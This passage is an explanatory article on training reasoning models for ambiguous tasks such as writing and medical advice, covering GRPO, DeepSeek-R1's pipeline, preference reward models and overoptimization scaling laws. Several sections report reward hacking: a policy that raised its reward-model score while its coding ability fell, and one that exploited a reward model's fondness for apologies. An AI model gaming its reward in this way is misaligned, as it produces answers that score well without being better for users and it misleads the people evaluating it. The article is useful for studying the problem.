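# Better reward signals or more human supervision: training reasoning models for writing, advice and other ambiguous tasks

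## How reasoning models are trained and what writing and advice lack

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate working, sometimes thousands of words long, before it answers. Developers produce this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning. The model makes an attempt, some procedure scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This has worked best where a program can do the scoring, by comparing a mathematical result with an answer key or by running code against tests. Cameron Wolfe notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that language models have advanced quickly on such tasks and less uniformly elsewhere.

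For much of what people ask of language models, such as short stories, cover letters and medical advice, nobody has an inexpensive and reliable way to tell good answers from bad. These kinds of task are ambiguous domains, and a developer who wants reasoning models to improve in them has two broad options. One is to build a better reward signal, meaning a source of scores that stays trustworthy while the model trains against it. The other is to use more human supervision, in which people write examples, compare answers, write criteria, grade or audit. Comparing these options requires knowing what makes a score suitable for training.

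### One round of training

The model being trained is called the policy. In each round, the policy receives a prompt, such as a competition mathematics problem, and generates several answers, each with its own reasoning. The answers differ because generation involves chance. A procedure scores each answer, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make the better ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes generating 16 answers for each question. A short template told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, and a program checked the answer against the known result. A second reward, with equal weight, was given for following the format.

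A verifiable reward is a score that a fixed rule computes. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a checking function replaces the reward model used in earlier practice. A reward model is a second model trained to predict which answers people, or another model, would prefer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual applications of verifiable rewards: mathematics, code with unit tests, formal logic, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games that can be won or lost.

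DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, does not use the raw rewards directly. It converts each one into an advantage, which measures how the answer did against the other answers to the same prompt:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The algorithm raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the first and fourth answers and lowers it in the second and third. A cap limits how much one update can change any token's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from an earlier copy of the model.

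If only one of the four answers is right, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, so each answer is scored relative to the others in its group. Older algorithms trained another model, about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group mean instead, and for this reason, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often run it with far more answers per prompt.

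DeepSeek trained its model for 10,400 updates, each using 512 scored answers, for a total of about 5.3 million. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

This training scores the final answer, but the update affects every token that led to it. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who peer reviewed DeepSeek's paper, explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that tangents and dead ends inside a correct solution get the same reward as the useful steps. In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that training an 8-billion-parameter model on final answers alone raised its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 40.5% to 55.8%, but also lengthened its average response from 5,727 to 6,936 tokens. Even the correct responses kept a good deal of redundant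 or mechanical text. In mathematics a user can skip the padding and read the result, but an essay has no result apart from its text, and a single score for the whole essay doesn't show which paragraph is weak.

### When scores tie, or nearly tie

If all four answers earn the same reward, whether 1 or 0, every numerator is zero, and so is the standard deviation. The formula is then undefined, so Liu and colleagues follow common practice and set the advantage to zero. Other implementations add a small constant to the denominator, and *BV-Blend* (2026) proves that the result is still exactly zero. Either way, the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Kambhampati says there is "no learning signal whatsoever" if all of, say, 15 guesses are wrong.

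*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that with rewards of 0 and 1, the signal is strongest when half the answers succeed, because the variance p(1 − p) peaks at a success rate of p = 0.5. Developers of models for mathematics can therefore reduce ties, where all answers to a problem get the same reward, by adjusting the difficulty of the problems. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several remedies for ties, including detecting tied groups and sampling again.

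Ties have another cause in writing tasks. A language model, called a grader, often scores the answers during training. It may well give 8 out of 10 to four competent but quite different cover letters, even if its written comments favour one of them. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) observes that standard training discards the comments and keeps only the score, so the optimiser cannot distinguish between answers with equal scores.

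Near-ties are worse, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If the grader gives four answers 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1, the mean is 7.05, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, exactly as for the mathematics problem with two right and two wrong answers. A tenth of a point now counts as much as the difference between right and wrong. This does no harm if the tenth reflects real quality, but if it is noise in the grader, the policy receives a full-strength update in an arbitrary direction. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) examines the same problem and finds that a grader's inconsistency can flip the sign of an answer's advantage once that inconsistency approaches the size of the true quality gap.

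*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the obvious fix of subtracting the mean but skipping the division. The experiment trained a small Llama model on prompts without checkable answers, using a reward model to score the responses. Skipping the division raised the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, from 48.7% to 52.6%. Its score on the creative-writing part of another benchmark, Arena-Hard, rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the error bars just overlap. The change made little difference on mathematics, where rewards were clean 0s and 1s. Language models judged the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard comparisons, so we can only guess whether human readers would see an improvement. Still, the contrast with mathematics is what we would expect from the arithmetic, because the standard formula suits a scorer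 that is seldom wrong.

### What makes a task easy to check

In his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He names five conditions that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality with little noise, and solutions to one problem can be ranked by quality. The table applies these conditions to three tasks. The proof in the table is written in a formal language such as Lean, where a program checks each step.

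| Condition | Formal proof | Short story | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good | Yes | No | On doses and drug interactions, yes; on trade-offs between risk and comfort, often no |
| Fast | Usually | Only with a grader | For stated facts; the effect on the patient may take years |
| Many checks at once | Yes | Only with a grader | Only with a grader |
| Low noise | Yes, if the formal statement captures the intended theorem | No | For gross errors; much less for overall quality |
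| Ranking of solutions | No, a proof passes or fails | Yes, but the order changes with the reader | Partly |

The formal proof fails only the fifth condition, and that does little harm. Wei notes that most benchmarks fail it too and that averaging many pass-or-fail results gives a graded score. A proof in ordinary prose is harder to check because someone has to read it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) places such proofs in a middle category of open-ended tasks whose correctness can still be checked against known solutions, unlike fully open-ended tasks, which have no ground truth.

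For the story and the advice, a grader can provide fast scoring at scale and some kind of ranking. It cannot provide agreement on what is good or low noise, and more computing power alone produces neither. Rules can check part of each task, though a story can satisfy every such rule and still be dull. For example, a program can count a story's words or confirm that a required phrase appears, and *Tulu 3* trained on verifiable instructions of roughly this sort.

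The boundary between verifiable tasks and other tasks is not sharp, because automatic checkers also reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects the training for both kinds of mistake, using the rates at which the checker makes them. Those rates can be defined only if there is a right answer, and for the short story there may be none.

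### Four sources of ambiguity

Tasks fall short of Wei's conditions for different reasons, and the reason determines which signal fails. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), draws part of this distinction. Writing is hard to check because quality is subjective or because many requirements apply at once, whereas open-ended questions are hard to check because acceptable responses are too diverse to match. Four reasons are worth distinguishing.

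Some advice can't be checked until long after it is given. Wei's example is a novel diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to verify, and career advice is similar. Measured outcomes are the closest thing advice has to an answer key, but late ones can't serve as rewards because training needs scores for one batch before it moves far on the next. Developers instead use substitutes that are available right away and can be informative, such as a user's immediate reaction or an expert's forecast.

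A second source of difficulty is that many different answers can be good, so matching against a reference answer doesn't work. Wolfe recounts how older automatic metrics, which counted the words an answer shared with a reference, correlated poorly with human preferences, since an answer can differ from the reference and be just as good. Of the four sources, this looks the most tractable. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to build small interactive web applications, which can be designed in endless valid ways. They listed required behaviours instead of writing a reference answer, and a language model assessed each attempt against the list. The pass rate on their main benchmark reached 41.25%, 14.4 percentage points above the same model before reinforcement learning. Their task is easier to assess than writing, though, because prose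 has few requirements as clear-cut as whether a button opens a panel.

A single score cannot capture disagreement between competent judges. Suppose two readers with opposite tastes score four stories. One gives 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the other gives 0, 1, 1 and 0. Every story averages 0.5, so the model learns nothing from the group. If a third reader shares the first one's taste, the averages become 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. Dividing each story's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, 1/6, gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update is the same as if all three readers had agreed, and the minority's taste has no effect on it. Without the division, the advantages would be a third as large as under unanimity. More careful scoring does not help, because none of the readers has made a mistake. A developer has to decide whose taste counts, or train for several tastes separately.

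Finally, only experts can judge quality in some tasks. A confident paragraph on drug interactions may read equally well whether it is right or dangerous, so ratings from lay users and non-specialist annotators are unreliable. Graders can also fail, because they struggle to evaluate answers to prompts they could not solve themselves, which Wolfe lists among their known biases. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that without a ground truth, a reward model cannot tell a fabricated but plausible step from a valid one by the text alone. Most readers cannot judge advanced mathematics either, but with an answer key, a program can check the answer just by comparing two numbers. For medical advice, the usual substitute for an answer key is expert labour. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations that Wolfe describes, scores each response against a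 rubric, a list of weighted criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation.

The short story is hard to grade mainly because many different answers can be good and people disagree. Medical advice can have all four problems at once, and fixing one may not fix another. Criteria written by physicians add expertise and allow varied wording, but they reflect what physicians believe will help, and the patient's outcome is still known only later.

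### The choice between signals and supervision

Better reward signals and more human supervision overlap, because in practice every reward signal draws on people somewhere. Even for a competition problem, someone wrote the question and its answer key. Wei treats answer keys and test cases as work done in advance that makes later checking trivial. A reward model typically learns from preference pairs, in which a person has marked the better of two answers, though another model can do the marking. A rubric reflects the judgement of whoever wrote or approved its criteria. Jin and colleagues say their own method puts human knowledge in the criteria and uses a language model for the assessment.

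Training methods differ in where the human work enters and how much of it each round needs. An answer key needs no further human work once it is written. At the other extreme, if people had scored each of DeepSeek's 5.3 million answers at one minute apiece, the job would have taken about 89,000 hours, or some 44 years of full-time work for one person. Scoring every answer by hand is not feasible at that scale, so developers who want people involved must either have them review a sample or train for far fewer rounds. For writing and similar tasks, DeepSeek combined human-annotated examples with only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

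The choice is therefore how to divide a limited number of skilled human hours. A developer can use them before training to build a signal that then scores millions of answers unattended, or during training to have people examine what the current policy writes and correct the signal or the policy as it changes. Building the signal first takes little human time per round, but the signal stays fixed while the policy changes, and long training against a fixed signal encourages reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality of the answers does not. Supervision during training keeps up with the policy, but it allows fewer rounds and is only as good as the supervisors' judgement. The best division depends mainly on how long a given signal stays reliable under training and how often people, alone or with a grader's help, recognise the better answer, both of which experiments can measure.

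## What DeepSeek-R1 did for tasks without a reliable check

DeepSeek had to make this choice when it extended its method for mathematics to train a general assistant. Its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, was trained on mathematics, code and logic using only rule-based rewards. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company didn't use reward models for reasoning tasks because they are open to reward hacking in large-scale training and retraining them takes a lot of computing power. DeepSeek left even mathematical proofs out of the training questions because their correctness is hard to determine, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version Nature published later in 2025.

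R1-Zero was hard to read, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning, and had limited ability in writing and open questions. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, in four steps from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, which means training it to imitate them. The result was Dev1.
2. Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards turned Dev1 into Dev2.
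3. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning examples, keeping only correct answers from the model trained in step 2. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model again on the whole set. This gave Dev3.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning, with both rules and reward models, produced R1.

The rules in steps 2 and 4 included one for style. To stop the model from mixing languages, DeepSeek rewarded it according to the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent but made its code slightly worse. A rule could therefore check one part of readability, but not most of what makes prose good.

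### Where people came in, and where a model replaced them

Much of DeepSeek's human annotation was editing and checking model output. For the first step, annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model then imitated those rewrites to produce more, and people checked the results. For writing and similar tasks, DeepSeek reused part of the fine-tuning data of DeepSeek-V3, its general chat model. For some of these tasks, V3 also generated reasoning before the answer, and annotators verified the output.

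V3, rather than people, supplied all the preference labels for the helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek took prompts from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data, and paired each with two candidate responses. V3 compared the two responses four times, in random order because a judge may favour whichever response comes first. DeepSeek averaged the four verdicts and kept a pair only if the scores differed by more than 1. It also kept the preferred and rejected responses comparable in length across the dataset, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers. This left 66,000 pairs.

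Under the instructions printed in the supplement, V3 had to write its own answer first, then compare both responses with it and correct any mistakes. It then had to consider whether each response was helpful, relevant and concise, and to weigh creativity and novelty "when needed". Human judgement influenced this reward model only indirectly, through the wording of those instructions and what V3 had learned in its own training. A separate safety reward model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

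During training, the helpfulness model scored only the final response, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere with the reasoning before it as little as possible.

### Four hundred steps

The second round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. It had found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. Most settings were the same as in the first round. If each step still used 512 answers, the reward models scored at most about 205,000 answers, compared with about 5.3 million scored by rules in R1-Zero's training.

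The supplement plots an example of reward hacking over about 700 training steps. The helpfulness model's score rises while the share of Codeforces programming problems that the policy solves in one attempt falls. The axis for that share runs from 0.28 to 0.36, so the drop is at most about 8 percentage points.

DeepSeek could see this damage because programming problems come with tests. Its plot is good evidence that long training against the reward model harmed a skill the reward model had not been built to assess. Some of the loss might be ordinary forgetting, since a model that practises one kind of task can get worse at another without exploiting any flaw in the reward. DeepSeek plotted no matching curve for writing, which would have required readers or a second judge, so it is unknown whether stories and letters improved, stalled or got worse over the same 700 steps.

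DeepSeek itself favours better reward signals. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the success of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than to large-scale human annotation. It says that a dependable reward model is difficult to build for tasks such as writing, but DeepSeek hopes that a robust one will eventually solve the problem.

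### What each stage added

If training on checkable tasks also improved writing and advice, developers would need neither a better reward signal nor more human supervision. DeepSeek's published scores for each training stage allow a first test of this. The AIME column shows scores on the school mathematics competition, and the other two columns show win rates on general requests.

| Model | Latest training step | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
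|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Rule-based rewards only | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | Thousands of examples of readable reasoning | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Rule-based rewards | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | About 800,000 examples, a quarter of them not reasoning tasks | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Rules, then rules and reward models together | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The step from Dev1 to Dev2 is the cleanest test because it consisted of rule-based reinforcement learning. Accuracy in mathematics rose by 15 points, while AlpacaEval rose by only 5.7 and Arena-Hard fell by 3.8. DeepSeek concluded that this training had limited influence on benchmarks of user preference. The last step raised mathematics by only 1.7 points, but AlpacaEval by 25.5 and Arena-Hard by 16.7. Before that step, the reasoning model was behind DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, V3, which scored 70.0 on AlpacaEval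 and 85.5 on Arena-Hard.

The reward models don't account for all of the final jump, because DeepSeek used them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps. But the earlier round of rule-based training had barely changed scores on these benchmarks, so most of the gain probably came from those 400 steps.

The scoring raises a more serious doubt, because another language model, GPT-4-Turbo, judged both benchmarks. DeepSeek had also used Arena-Hard's prompt format to label its preference pairs, so its reward model learned to predict the kind of verdict an Arena-Hard judge gives. The jump may come partly from better answers and partly from a closer fit to model judges' preferences, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

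Dev1's AlpacaEval score was twice R1-Zero's, which suggests that a small set of edited examples is very valuable, though much of the difference may come from learning to present an answer. The judge saw only the text after the reasoning, and R1-Zero tended to put little there except the final answer.

### Controlled tests of transfer

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) later isolated the effect better in *Where and What to Reward?* by varying the prompts and the reward separately. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each time. The prompts were either competition mathematics or open-ended conversation, and the reward came from either a rule that checked the answer or a reward model without access to the answer key.

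| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, rule | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a rule-based reward produced 45% of the AlpacaEval gain and 71% of the Arena-Hard gain that came from training on conversation with a reward model. That is more than DeepSeek's step from Dev1 to Dev2 would suggest, probably because the starting points differ. A base model has had little practice in answering requests, and learning to answer mathematics problems may help it answer requests of any kind. Dev1 had already learned to answer requests from examples.

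More checkable data didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size trained by other researchers on 46 times as many questions with known answers from many subjects, scored 30.3 and 65.0, about the same as training on mathematics alone. Changing only the reward on mathematics prompts added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, so most of the remaining gain also required open-ended prompts. Training on open-ended prompts carried over almost completely to mathematics, as the MATH500 column shows, although training with the rule still did slightly better on the hardest competition problems.

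The order of training also mattered. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on conversation first and then on mathematics with a rule-based reward, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. When they started with mathematics, as DeepSeek did, the model scored 48.8 on AlpacaEval but had the best mathematics scores of any of their 4-billion-parameter models. The Arena-Hard score ended near 80 with either order.

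Language models also judged these results. When the researchers replaced the judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the ranking stayed the same, but the AlpacaEval gap between the mathematics and conversation models shrank from 31 points to 13. The ranking is therefore more certain than the size of the gap. The models also answered without a long chain of reasoning, so the experiment tests transfer from the reward and prompts, not from extended thinking.

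In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to reason before answering everyday requests, with a reward model scoring the response. These models scored 10 to 25 points higher than comparable models that had learned to reason on mathematics, averaged over three chat benchmarks and one creative writing benchmark. The two groups also differed in data and training method, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much reasoning learned on mathematics fails to transfer to these tasks.

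Their other comparison is better controlled. It used six pairs of models, and the two models in each pair had the same starting model and reward model, but one reasoned first and the other answered directly. Reasoning raised the average chat score in all six pairs, by 3.3 to 8.2 points, but its effect on creative writing ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 4.8. *R2-Write* (2026) compared finished models and found that Qwen3 models and R1 also did better on two writing benchmarks than their counterparts that don't reason first, though the gains were much smaller than in mathematics. Reasoning can evidently help with ambiguous tasks, more reliably with general requests than with creative writing.

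Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only on mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised its average on four tests that they classed as "non-reasoning" from 45.7 to 53.2, while fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions to the same problems lowered it to between 21.1 and 29.0. The four tests cover conversational question answering, common sense about time, instruction following and the detection of false statements. The conversational questions supplied 60% of the improvement, and instruction following hardly changed. All four tests have checkable answers, so the experiment is weak evidence that the gains would transfer to essays or career advice. It does give developers a good reason to prefer reinforcement learning to imitation if they want to preserve a model's other abilities.

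### What human readers preferred

People judged the finished R1 on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models. In January 2025, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. But that ranking pools every kind of request, including mathematics and code, so it can't show whether R1 had become a better writer.

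*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a small blinded experiment in which seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories, each pair written from the same premise. In 20 of the pairs, one story came from R1 and the other from V3. The readers chose R1's story in 42.9% of votes, with a 95% interval from 27.4% to 57.5%. They more often found R1's stories emotionally provoking (61.4%), but not more engaging (39.3%, with an interval that includes 50%). In the other 40 pairs, they leaned towards GPT-5 over the older GPT-4o, by 60.0% or 62.9% depending on how long GPT-5 reasoned, but those intervals also include 50%.

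The experiment had so few readers and stories that it could have missed a moderate advantage for either side. The readers also agreed with one another barely more than they would have by chance, which the researchers attribute mainly to real differences in taste. But the experiment does rule out a preference for R1 anywhere near as strong as the automatic scores imply. An automatic judge, built from several language models, chose R1's story in 95% of the same pairs. Across all 60 pairs, it chose the reasoning model's story 98.3% of the time, while only 55.2% of human votes did.

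The researchers had tuned this judge on an earlier collection of stories, where its ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.644. R1's benchmark scores came from a different judge, so this one's bias can't simply be subtracted from them. But the result shows that a judge can track human ratings fairly well when stories differ widely in quality and still mislead when comparing two strong models that are close in quality, as developers must do late in training.

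## Reward models trained on preferences

When a task has no answer key, the score usually comes from a reward model trained on preference pairs, as DeepSeek's was for helpfulness. A label such as "the first letter is better" only compares two answers, but an algorithm like GRPO requires a number for each, so developers train the reward model on these comparisons to score individual answers.

### From comparisons to scores

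Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model is a language model with an output layer that produces one number, r, for a prompt and an answer. The difference between two such numbers gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

For each labelled pair, training minimises the loss −log P, where P is the probability that the model assigns to the actual preference. Suppose the model scores the preferred letter at 2.0 and the other at 1.0. Then P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the wrong way round, P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Each update raises the preferred letter's score relative to the other's, in proportion to 1 − P, so the push is 2.7 times as large when the scores are the wrong way round. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLMR*, used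 this loss to train a reward model for creative writing at the Chinese company Tencent on 200,000 human-labelled pairs.

Only differences between scores matter. Adding 5 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and GRPO subtracts the group mean anyway.

The formula also places all answers on a single scale, which causes a problem when tastes differ. If 60% of readers prefer story A to story B because of taste, the model learns a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It would learn the same gap if every reader found A slightly better but chose B by mistake 40% of the time, and in both cases the policy learns to write like A.

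### How far a policy can train against a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy trains for a long time against such a score. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which were used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then trained policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

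They measured the distance a policy had travelled by its KL divergence, which captures how far its probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score in reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α governs the early gains and β how quickly they erode. The slope of this curve is α − β − β log d, which equals zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). The second derivative, −β/d, is negative, so this point is a maximum. Substituting it back gives a peak gain of β times d.

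With α = 1 and β = 0.3, for example, the gain peaks at 3.1 when d = exp(2.33), or about 10.3, a KL divergence of about 106. If training continues, the gain falls back to zero at d = 28, because the curve always crosses zero at e times the peak distance. With a slightly less robust reward model, where β = 0.4, the gain peaks at only 1.8, when d = 4.5.

Noise in the reward model can't explain the fall by itself. If the score equals true quality plus independent noise of the same variance, then on average half of any rise in the score is a real rise in quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in nearly every training pair, the reward model favours length well past the point where it helps. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives a cruder example, in which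 a reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy exploited this pattern until training collapsed.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α hardly changed. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, did not improve the gold score at a given distance and acted only like stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

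They also calculated, but did not test, the effect of collecting fresh preferences during training and fitting a new reward model for each of k stages. If every stage restarts the curve with the same α and β, the total gain becomes d(α − β log d + β log k). In the example above, using two stages instead of one raises the gain at d = 10.3 from 3.1 to 5.2 and doubles the distance at which the gain peaks. This is a strong argument for collecting more human preferences during training, but it assumes that each new reward model is as good on the policy's latest answers as the original was on the first ones. The returns also diminish, since each doubling of the number of stages adds the same 2.1 at that distance.

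### What later work confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The 2022 formula fitted well when GPT-4's judgments were used in place of true reward, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact position of the peak.

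*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If K is too small, the policy doesn't use all the information in the labels. If K grows faster than log M, the policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors.

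They tested the part about M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, small reward models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they generated up to 8,192 answers per prompt, selected the answer the reward model scored highest, and recorded the peak gold score as the number of answers varied. The square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, although log M did about as well for the smallest reward models. The fit was still good when noise reversed a third of the labels.

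When the number of comparisons, M, grows 500-fold from 600 to 300,000, √log M grows by only 40%. A developer who already has a large set of preferences should therefore expect little improvement from more of the same kind. But the theory assumes that someone chooses the pairs in advance, so it doesn't cover fresh labels on the policy's newest answers, which the staged calculation relies on.

Neither study tested the law on human preferences. Gao and colleagues point out that a labeller may pick an answer that only appears to be what they want, and a gold model can't reveal this kind of error. For writing and advice, where appearance strongly affects how people judge an answer, true quality may start to fall earlier than the law predicts.

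### Graders that reason and compare two answers

If the decline happens because the reward model relies on superficial features, a model that examines the text more closely might delay it. Newer reward models write out an analysis before giving a verdict, and many compare two answers instead of scoring one. Developers can train these graders much as they train a model on mathematics, because the preference label provides a correct verdict for each pair, even though writing itself has no answer key.

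Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, built such a grader at the Chinese company Alibaba and trained a writing model against it. They worked mainly with Chinese text, in five steps:

1. They took about 30,000 preference pairs for writing and kept some 10,000 in which an existing scalar reward model, one that outputs a single number, gave the preferred answer a high score and a clear lead.
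2. They wrote a template with general principles: following instructions, usefulness, relevance and harmlessness. For each prompt, the grader adds criteria of its own, compares the two answers, weights the criteria and gives each answer a score of up to 10.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 1,000 of the pairs in both orders. It favoured whichever answer came first about 60% of the time, so the team kept only the 500 pairs where both verdicts matched the label. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B-Base on these examples.
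4. Reinforcement learning then gave the grader +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, with a smaller reward for a correct verdict by a margin of less than two points.
5. To train the writing model, they had it produce a group of answers to each prompt and picked one at random as the reference. The grader compared every answer with this reference. Answers that beat it received an advantage of +1 and the rest −1.

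Drawing the reference from the policy's own answers keeps the comparison balanced as the policy improves. A fixed reference would soon lose to nearly every new answer, so comparing the group with it would provide almost no information. A randomly drawn reference can also be unusually good or bad, so the team discarded a prompt if 13 or more of its 16 answers beat the reference or 13 or more lost to it.

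The method also avoids GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences between scores. But a nearly random verdict between two equally good stories still produces a full +1 or −1. To reduce this noise, the grader can vote several times, with +1 only for an answer that wins every vote, but a second vote raised the writing model's scores by less than 1%.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), also at Alibaba, used a similar recipe for story continuation in *Rewarding Creativity*. Professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs. Their labels came without reasoning, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote it. The team fine-tuned the grader on about 1,400 examples in which Gemini agreed with the screenwriters whichever continuation it saw first. They used the remaining pairs for reinforcement learning, along with extra pairs on which several language models had agreed. But an appendix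 describes the preference data as machine annotations, so it is unclear how much the grader learned from the screenwriters' judgments.

### How often reward models agree with people about writing

Both teams tested their graders on pairs with known preferences. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Pairs | Scalar reward model | Reasoning grader | General model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative and workplace writing, Jia and colleagues | 1,036 | 64.7% | 57.5% | 53.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
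| Messages and social posts, Jia and colleagues | 831 | 62.8% | 54.8% | 46.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Story continuations, Li and colleagues | 500 | 54.1% | 68.3% | 60.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 62.0% (Claude Sonnet 4) |

Sampling error alone is about ±3 percentage points for the two larger tests and ±4 for the smallest, so neither the scalar model for stories nor Claude's judgement of messages and posts differed reliably from guessing.

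These accuracies are far below those that reward models reach on general benchmarks. Jia and colleagues also tested two public scalar models that score 94% and 95% on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 comparisons in chat, reasoning and safety. On the two writing tests, they scored between 54% and 57%. A high score on a general benchmark is therefore almost no evidence that a reward model can judge prose. Some of the shortfall must come from disagreement among the people who labeled the data, since no model can match everyone's preferences when they conflict.

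The two teams got opposite results on which kind of model is more accurate. Differences in data probably explain part of this. The scalar model in *Writing-Zero* learned from all 200,000 of the company's preference pairs, including those for other tasks, while the grader learned from about 10,000. The team also stopped training the grader early because it was judging more than 95% of the training prompts either always correctly or always wrongly, which left little to learn from. Li and colleagues had fewer human labels, but their grader could also learn from Gemini's written reasoning, which a scalar model cannot use. Reasoning may therefore help most when labels are scarce and a stronger model can supply explanations.

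### The more accurate reward model did not train the better writer

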